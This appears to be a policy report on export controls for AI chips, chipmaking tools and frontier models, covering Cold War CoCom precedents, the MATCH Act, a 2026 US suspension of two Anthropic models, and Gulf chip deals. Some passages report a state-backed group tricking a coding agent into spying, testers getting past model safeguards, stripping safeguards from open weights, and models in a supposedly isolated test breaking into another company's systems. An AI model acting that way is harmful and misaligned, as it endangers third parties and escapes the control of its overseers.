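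American officials had repeatedly told the Finns that little technology was leaking through their country. Jensen-Eriksen suggests they pressed anyway because CoCom members would resist strict rules if Soviet buyers could simply switch to Finland, and because once one neutral state had a Gold Card, companies in the others would be at a disadvantage until their governments got one too. One outsider tightening its controls therefore gave the next a reason to do the same, a response that the tax models could not guarantee for chips. This depended on the United States rewarding stricter controls with better access.

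Negotiating alone put neutral countries at a disadvantage. Denmark, as a CoCom member, could join other small members to block an American proposal, while neutral Sweden had to keep proving that it was reliable. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries. The United States had also promised by law to lift nearly all controls on exports to countries whose own controls met certain standards, but the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the government had not yet certified any country.

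Most neutral states made only limited promises about goods they produced themselves. This matters less for today's hosts, which have few chips of their own to sell. But their task is harder in one respect, because they have to watch customers who use their chips remotely, whereas Finnish customs officers had to stop goods at the border.

### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to bring their controls on chipmaking tools closer to those of the United States, though the three governments published no text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. In September it began requiring licences for the better models of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which can also make advanced chips but need more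 steps. In 2024 the Dutch extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had already restricted through its extraterritorial rules.

The controls have not yet reduced the toolmakers' total sales much. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, and for 33% of its revenue in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, made nearly half its sales in China in early 2024. Chinese chipmakers were buying as many unrestricted tools as they could before the rules tightened again. The two companies would presumably have sold more without the controls, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much more. They worry most about the next round of restrictions, which could reach the ordinary tools that make up most of these sales.

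American critics say the allied controls still have two large gaps. First, American toolmakers may not supply certain Chinese factories at all, while Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict particular tools and let companies sell others to the same factories. Second, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the allies let their companies service tools they could no longer sell. The Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, says in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of Dutch DUV immersion machines and that they need constant servicing. A ban on servicing would therefore affect machines already in China, but it would not work on smuggled AI chips, which can run for years without help from Nvidia.

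Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the US Congress on 2 April 2026 to try to close both gaps. It would restrict sales and servicing for advanced Chinese chip factories and for three named companies, the chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allied governments would have 150 days to match the American rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, the latest step recorded in AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

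Supporters of the MATCH Act have a reasonable complaint. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American rules are stricter than those of allies and put American companies last. Having allies match American rules would also limit backfilling. But although the bill has "multilateral" in its name, Washington alone would set the terms. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise politically ambitious and its operation ambiguous.

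Nearly every advanced tool contains some American technology, and the MATCH Act would set the threshold for American content at zero, so the threat would cover almost all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes this reach as a likely sticking point. In 1990, German manufacturers said American re-export rules had become easier to live with because they applied only to goods with more than 25% American content.

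The United States has tried before to impose its export controls on foreign companies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States stopped sales of pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union and extended the ban to foreign companies that used American parts. Britain and France took legal measures to stop companies on their territory from complying. Wallerstein and Snyder say the quarrel made the leading allies suspicious of American motives in CoCom for years. The neutral states gave in a few years later, but they were smaller and more dependent. They also gained something new by cooperating, while the MATCH Act offers the Netherlands only the chance to avoid a penalty.

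### What held these regimes together

The Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that the methods of half a century ago will work less well against China. CoCom members had a common enemy, little outside competition and a leader that could afford to carry much of the cost. AI chip controls have these advantages to differing degrees.

#### A common threat

CoCom's members argued about which technologies to control, but they never seriously disputed that Soviet access to advanced technology was dangerous. Their support for the controls faded as that fear did. In 1990 European officials told the American delegation that they no longer found a Soviet invasion credible, and they wanted much shorter lists. A member of the European Parliament had proposed abolishing CoCom's controls altogether. The committee closed in 1994.

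American allies share some of Washington's fears about China, but China is one of their biggest customers, which the Soviet Union never was for most CoCom members. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration could not, or would not, name a hostile state. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model might bring their views closer together, though an accident involving an American model could push them further apart.

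#### Few other suppliers

The 1987 panel thought CoCom could control only goods that few friendly non-member countries could make. Personal computers soon failed to meet this condition. In 1990, the American delegation saw controlled computer parts on sale in street-corner shops in Hong Kong.

AI chips are much better suited to export controls because so few companies make EUV machines, leading chips and high-bandwidth memory. Supply is most concentrated for the tools, and less so for finished chips because China makes its own. Chinese toolmakers are also trying to replace foreign machines, so even the advantage in tools may not last.

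#### A leader that pays

American aid probably helped Western Europe form the habit of cooperating on export controls. In 1949 the aid came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, though the president never carried out the threat. Aid can't be the whole explanation for the cooperation, because by 1955 it was worth less than the trade with the East, and CoCom lasted another 39 years.

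The US government also had less trouble with its own companies during the Cold War. Bloomfield and Gordon point out that it funded 65% of American research and development in 1960, and that NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. Companies therefore had little reason to anger the government, their best customer. By 2024 the federal share of research spending was 19%, and Nvidia reported no revenue from direct federal contracts. The heads of Nvidia and Micron travelled to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, while their companies were seeking permission to sell more to China.

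This is the condition that AI chip controls meet least well. The United States can still offer access to its chips, which may be enough for a host state with no other source, as access to American technology was for Finland. Access to the chips is worth much less to the Netherlands, whose largest technology company makes the machines needed to produce them.

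## Agreements on access to AI models

Besides chips, the United States can offer its partners access to frontier AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the fifty top-ranked models in one index all come from the United States or China. Even the Netherlands therefore has to get its frontier models from abroad. But a promise of access is hard to make credible. Chips keep working after delivery whatever the US government later decides, while a model that Dutch companies use over a network can stop working the same evening, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026.

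### What there is to control

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive, while the chips needed to train such a model fill a large building. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

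A developer can immediately cut off access to a model it runs, but by then customers may have distilled it by training their own models on its answers. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak. Customers had access to Fable 5 for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left very little time for distillation. Distillation probably still helps Chinese labs keep up, even if it contributed little to Kimi K3.

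A company with access to an AI model can learn to make a similar one, whereas nobody learns to make chips by using them. Each new member of an agreement on model access is therefore another possible source of leaks.

### From a rule on weights to a letter about access

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and did not restrict open weights. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about three months to perform that many operations.

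The government deleted the weights control in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the rule. Holland & Knight report that the government also deleted a related provision on weights produced abroad. The November rule still affects models indirectly. A chip exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre rents large amounts of compute to a customer that supplies models to a Chinese company.

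By then the government had found a quicker way to control models. On 2 June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days, before their release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

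The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the model most customers used. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)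 gives 1 July as the date access returned, 19 days after the shutdown.

#### The disputed trigger

The government did not publish the first letter, and accounts of what prompted it conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, although this evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake.

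Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) adds a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

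Other governments need to know which account is right to judge their own risk. If the government acted because of a dangerous capability, its partners can expect the same treatment for any model that has it. If it acted because of a quarrel with one company, they cannot predict the next order.

#### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers goods, software and technology that pass from one party to another. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, its answers and its use. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Certain answers, such as instructions for an attack, might count as controlled technology. It is far from clear whether using the model is itself an export.

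The government's past positions weaken the case that it already has power over remote access. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

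The letter also used a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for every foreigner. The department had often sent companies such letters before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that they usually concerned sales to particular buyers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls within days, leaving open whether the directive was lawful.

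Whether export law covers remote use matters for an agreement because members would need a legal power to do what they promise. If it does not, the United States cannot rely on it to refuse a customer on a partner's behalf. Other members might need new laws too.

### Why members pay for alternatives

A government that wants foreign customers for its AI models has good reason to promise them lasting access, but its incentives change if a security scare occurs once they depend on those models. It then has good reason to break the promise, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Customers can anticipate this, so they spend money on alternatives while they still have full access.

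Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a member. If the member loses access, a well-prepared fallback is worth 70 a year, and improvising is worth 20. Keeping the fallback ready costs 5 a year. Since the fallback saves the member 50 in a year without access, it is worth having if the chance of such a year is above 10%. If a guarantee lowered that chance to 5%, the member could drop the fallback and save the 5 a year, and the producer could charge more to share in the saving.

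The fallback also reduces the producer's leverage. An unprepared member loses 80 if it is cut off, but a prepared one loses only 30, so each cut-off that leads members to prepare makes the next threat less effective.

The June shutdown alone doesn't justify spending much on a fallback. If members lost access for 19 days every year, the fallback would save them about 2.6 a year, roughly half its cost. It makes sense only for a member that fears a cut-off lasting months or coming during a cyberattack, when a day without the model could do far more damage than usual. This applies more to government networks and power grids than to most businesses.

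Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for such users would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many states could afford this but could not afford to train their own frontier models, which takes billions of dollars for each new generation.

#### Satellite navigation and encryption

Satellite navigation is the best-known case of allies paying for a substitute. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Rather than rely on GPS, China developed BeiDou, Europe developed Galileo and Russia restored its GLONASS system. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies duplicate the service.

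Galileo is evidence of the commitment problem, though Europe also wanted its own space industry and might have built something even without the fear of losing access to GPS. The case gives less reason for optimism about the remedy. A navigation satellite does roughly the same job for a decade or more, so Europe could catch up with GPS and stay level. But if a state spends years catching up with today's AI models, the frontier will have moved by then. A full substitute for American models is therefore harder to build than Galileo was, but a partial one is much cheaper because others release open-weight models for free.

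Export controls can be hard to maintain when the controlled thing is easy to copy, as the United States found with encryption in the 1990s. It treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. American companies complained about lost business, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

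The history of export controls on encryption software is a good guide to controls on open-weight models, which also spread as files, but a poor guide to controls on closed models. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, whereas building a frontier model takes a great many chips. Controls on a closed model can hold as long as its developer keeps the weights secret.

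### Reactions to the shutdown

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined calls for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). *Dependence Day*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which advises the French government on digital matters, called the episode a wake-up call for Europe.

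Suppliers outside the United States saw an opportunity in the shutdown. The day after it, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) collect these examples in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* and add that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think also build on Qwen.

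Critics of the directive argue that it helped China. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA says that it denied China little, because China already has similar tools for finding software flaws, and that it pushed European and Asian customers towards less erratic suppliers. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who objected that the government was banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version.

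There is little evidence so far of a large shift. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the shutdown can have affected only the timing and marketing of GLM-5.2 and the Rio model. K2-Think dates from 2025, before the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before June. Many customers were already switching to Chinese models, which are cheap, and the shutdown gave them another reason to do so.

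The order may also have been less hostile than it appears. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government was attempting a safety intervention and that export control was the only legal tool available. On this view, the order applied to foreigners because export law does, and Americans lost the models too. This seems right about the motive, but partners still lost access, even if that was not the aim.

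### The security case

The government's supporters can cite real attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic later reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the safeguards on such a model fail, attackers anywhere can use it until the developer notices.

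Hoefer makes probably the best argument for acting early, which is that a government can restore access after a mistaken suspension but cannot take back a capability that has spread. Losing two models for nineteen days seems a small harm if the danger was real. Officials had also tried persuasion first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release.

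The strength of the security argument depends on what else attackers can use. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling any model with a dangerous capability and controlling only models that add something attackers can't get elsewhere. If other public models could do the same thing, as Anthropic says, suspending these two protected very little and also took useful tools from people defending networks. The argument therefore supports a power to suspend models more strongly than it supports this suspension. It also didn't require the government to keep its criteria secret or to treat Britain and Japan like Russia.

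### What an agreement can do while open-weight models are strong

Members of an agreement on model access could refuse customers access to closed models, but those customers could still download open ones. The value of a refusal depends on how much worse the open models are at the tasks members want to prevent.

British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 recently discovered flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In another test, the model must break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

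| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the test, so those models would do less for an ordinary customer than they did in the test. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but the margin of error is wide because the scores come from a single set of 41 tasks.

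Withholding closed models does little to protect badly defended networks but, for now, quite a lot to protect well-defended software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt on a similar simulated network cost about £65. At that price, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need about ten attempts, or £650, per successful break-in, compared with about £100 for a closed model that succeeds two times in three. The difference would deter few serious attackers, although ten noisy attempts are easier to detect than two. Against a browser engine maintained by skilled engineers, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result.

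That protection is temporary, because the leading Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. An agreement could use those months to give defenders in every member state the newest models first. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it let a few dozen companies and the US government test a Mythos model before anyone else. The approvals of 26 June went to American institutions, but attackers also look for flaws in German hospitals and Japanese banks. A head start helps only as far as people use it to repair flaws, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

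Members could also share information about customers who appear to be distilling models, and require resellers to check who is behind an account. Otherwise a customer whose account is closed in one country may regain access through a reseller in another. Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners supplement their existing limits on compute with controls on access to running models, since people will find a way round any single control.

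Members would probably achieve less by restricting open weights themselves. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use models where nobody is monitoring them. In July 2026, American officials considered limiting Chinese open-weight models. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies opposed broad restrictions, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. The leading developers of closed models had not signed the statement when it was first published.

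Such limits would also worsen the commitment problem. If a member keeps an open-weight model in case it loses access to Fable, American restrictions could cover both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, and the hardware to run them.

Controls on customers do not prevent accidents at the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agreement would need rules on testing and reporting to address such accidents.

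#### If China keeps its best models at home

All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away strong models, which the Chinese government could stop. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment before a model's public release, and Compliance Week argues that it would need to add little to those rules to control whether weights leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might impose such controls if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

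If releases stopped, states would keep the weights they already had, but a fallback that was six months behind would be about a year and a half behind a year later. In the earlier example, suppose the fallback's value falls from 70 to 40. It then reduces a member's loss by only 20 in a year without access, so it is worth having only if the chance of losing access exceeds 25%. Even a prepared member would lose 60 instead of 30 in such a year. Members would depend more on the United States and have less reason to maintain a fallback, unless developers elsewhere released weights of similar quality.

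American controls on closed models would give more protection in that case, because attackers would also have to rely on ageing open weights. Both sides would then gain more from a model agreement, but a member would need a much firmer guarantee before relying on it. China has a reason to avoid this outcome, since its companies' open releases attract users who might otherwise be drawn to an American guarantee.

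### What a credible guarantee would contain

No producer would sign a guarantee that did not let it act in an emergency. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers judged unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It is difficult to allow such action without leaving members in the same position as in June.

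The grounds for suspension would need to be public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard links its findings to any restriction. Members could agree on the tests and on which results would justify a suspension, including whether it matters that other models have the same capabilities. They would also need to see the evidence confidentially, because otherwise the producer could claim any result.

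An emergency suspension could expire after, say, 14 days unless a panel of the members' testing institutes agreed to extend it. In June the government took two weeks to exempt anyone. To avoid such a delay, hospitals, banks and grid operators in every member state could apply for approval in advance and keep their access while officials investigated.

A rule that a producer may not cut off members while serving its own citizens would probably do the most good. Anthropic's inability to tell foreigners from Americans had a somewhat similar effect, because American businesses also lost the models and had good reason to press for their return. That pressure may be missing next time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, which could let it cut off only foreign users.

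Members would still have to trust the United States to follow the rules. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a promise by the Commerce Department, which can send another letter at any time. Money set aside in advance could compensate members for a suspension that broke the terms, though probably not for a successful attack on a power grid. American developers earn more and more from foreign customers and don't want to lose them, but that did not prevent the June order.

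The firmest assurance of continued access would be a copy of the model's weights. A developer could place an older model in a guarded data centre in a member state, where an independent custodian would switch it on only if the producer broke the agreement. Developers would be unlikely to agree to this for their newest models, because stolen weights can't be recovered. The risk is much smaller for a model about as capable as the best open-weight ones, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can already download. For the same reason, the copy would add little to a member's fallback today. A copy would be worth much more if China stopped releasing its best weights, but by then it might be too late to negotiate one.

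## How the gains are divided among members

A producer state can offer chips, money, investment or guaranteed access to AI models in return for cooperation. How much a member can ask for depends on how badly the others need its participation and on what it would get without them. An agreement can make its members much better off in total and still fail because one of them gets less than it would alone.

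### What a replaceable member is worth

A state's outside option is what it gets without a deal, and its government has no reason to sign for less. A veto player is a state whose refusal prevents the deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 90 and needs a chip designer, a toolmaker and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), each in a different state. None of the three states can get any of the 90 without the other two, so all three are veto players with an outside option of zero.

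Any split that gives each state something is better for all of them than no deal, so they need some other way to choose one. A common benchmark is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each state its average contribution over all the orders in which the states could join. Three states can join in six orders. In each order, the first two states add nothing, and the third completes the chain and adds the whole 90. Each state comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 30.

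Adding a second foundry state that can fully replace the first makes four states, which can join in 24 orders. A foundry state adds 90 only if it joins third, after the designer and the toolmaker but before the other foundry state. That happens in two of the 24 orders, so each foundry state gets 7.5, and the designer and toolmaker get 37.5 each. The first foundry state loses three quarters of its share even though its factories are as good as before.

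The loss is smaller if the second foundry can do only part of the work, and larger if it is in the designer's state. In the table, a partial second foundry can produce a third of the agreement's value without the first.

| Second foundry | Designer | Toolmaker | First foundry | Second foundry's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| Partial, in a fourth state | 32.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
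| Full, in a fourth state | 37.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Partial, in the designer's state | 35 | 35 | 20 | same as designer |
| Full, in the designer's state | 45 | 45 | 0 | same as designer |

Taiwan is in the position of the first foundry state. TSMC owns the new factories in Arizona, so its shareholders may lose nothing, but the American government could rely on those factories if Taiwan refused to cooperate. Taiwan's security is also at stake, because its role in chip production gives other countries a reason to help defend it.

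Each member has reason to welcome duplicate capacity in every industry except its own. The Netherlands gains from new foundries, which buy ASML's machines and improve the country's bargaining position. A second maker of EUV machines would weaken that position, as a second foundry weakens Taiwan's. Japan is already more exposed than the Netherlands because its toolmakers compete with American ones in many kinds of equipment.

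A duplicate outside the agreement also reduces the total gain. If China develops a good substitute for Dutch machines, common controls achieve less and the members have less than 90 to divide. Duplicating Taiwan's chip plants in another member country may increase the total, because a war over Taiwan would otherwise stop most advanced chip production. The other members could use part of that increase to compensate Taiwan.

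The Shapley value is a benchmark for a fair split, but real bargaining can leave the weaker side with less. If one foundry state asks for 7.5, the other can offer to do the work for 5, and the bidding could push both states' shares close to zero.

Outside options also change the split. In the three-state version, if the designer's state could gain 30 alone by controlling its own exports, its Shapley value would rise to 50 and the other two would get 20 each. Threats do too. If refusing to join would instead leave the toolmaker's state 15 worse off than before, its value would fall from 30 to 20 and the other two would get 35 each. The MATCH Act, the bill that would extend American rules to allied toolmakers, is a threat of this kind to the Netherlands and Japan.

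### Chips for the Gulf

The largest chip deals so far are with Gulf states, which have money, energy and land but no veto over chip production. In May 2025 the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, a fifth of them for G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It also agreed to invest a dollar for every dollar of chips it receives, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) adds that the UAE will build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

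The United States gains less from these promises than the sums promised. An Emirati fund that puts $1 billion into a data centre in Texas owns part of it and expects a return. The United States gets jobs, taxes and cheaper capital, which are worth much less than $1 billion. Some of the money might have come anyway, since the UAE had already invested over $1 trillion in the United States by July 2026, according to the US government. The matching promise also accounts for only a small part of the pledge. Assuming a chip costs $50,000, 500,000 chips a year would require $25 billion of investment a year, while the whole pledge comes to $140 billion a year.

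The United States was slow to approve exports, issuing the first licences in October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest. Those licences included no chips for G42. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, reports that in November the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met certain conditions. Saudi Arabia had raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion that week, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

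The UAE now has better terms than Saudi Arabia. Under a US rule of July 2026, the Emirati government, G42, G42's cloud division Core42 and a list of American companies building in the UAE can buy advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

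Under the same rule, the UAE may have to give up ownership of G42 and Core42 in return. If the two companies do not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether registering in an American state would satisfy it or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Becoming a US company would also make it harder for G42 to sell "sovereign AI", its promise that governments can use its data centres without coming under US law. The UAE has some leverage, because Microsoft is a shareholder in G42 and Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

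In the newest deal, on 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) notes that this is far more than the 35,000 each that the United States approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. The announcement refers to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion but mentions no dollar-for-dollar matching. The deal requires checks on customers and on physical and remote access, which the Commerce Department will monitor.

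American companies therefore receive four fifths of the chips in the Emirati deal and two thirds in the Qatari deal. The operator of a data centre collects the revenue, and the host state gets taxes, jobs and perhaps a partnership with the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

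#### Why the Gulf states pay

Side payments usually go from a coalition to a state that is reluctant to join, but in these deals the Gulf states pay full price for the chips and promise investment as well. One reason is that the United States can choose among them. Suppose a project worth 60 needs one chip supplier and one host, and any of three states could be the host. The Shapley values are 45 for the supplier and 5 for each possible host. If the three hosts bargained as one, they would get 30 between them, or 10 each. The real split is probably less one-sided, because American companies want more sites than one Gulf state can provide. But each Gulf state has negotiated separately, which helps the United States.

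The Gulf states may also have less to offer than their building plans suggest. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

Some of the gains may go to people close to the decision rather than to the American public or other members of an agreement. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals, and said before the November elections that they would investigate if they won Congress.

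Washington considered asking its close allies for investment too. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that officials were discussing a rule requiring foreign states to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before buying 200,000 or more chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) suggests the rule may have seemed too burdensome.

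Even the gains from existing deals are uncertain. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Three days later his Commerce Department approved the 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar. The threatened tax would reduce what Qatar gets from the deal but not the number of chips it may import.

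### The US government's share of sales to China

The US government has also taken a share of American companies' revenue from chip sales to China. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip there, three months after stopping the sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

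Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that the 25% tariff on the more powerful H200 applies when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The government may tax the chips on arrival because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

These rules also protect American customers. A company may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers, and the shipments to China may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The rules give allied customers no similar priority, although chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for Japan or Germany.

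Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25% tariff on all of these sales would have brought in $600 million, but some of the chips were not H200s. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China was restricting imports. The tariff is therefore now an unreliable source of income.

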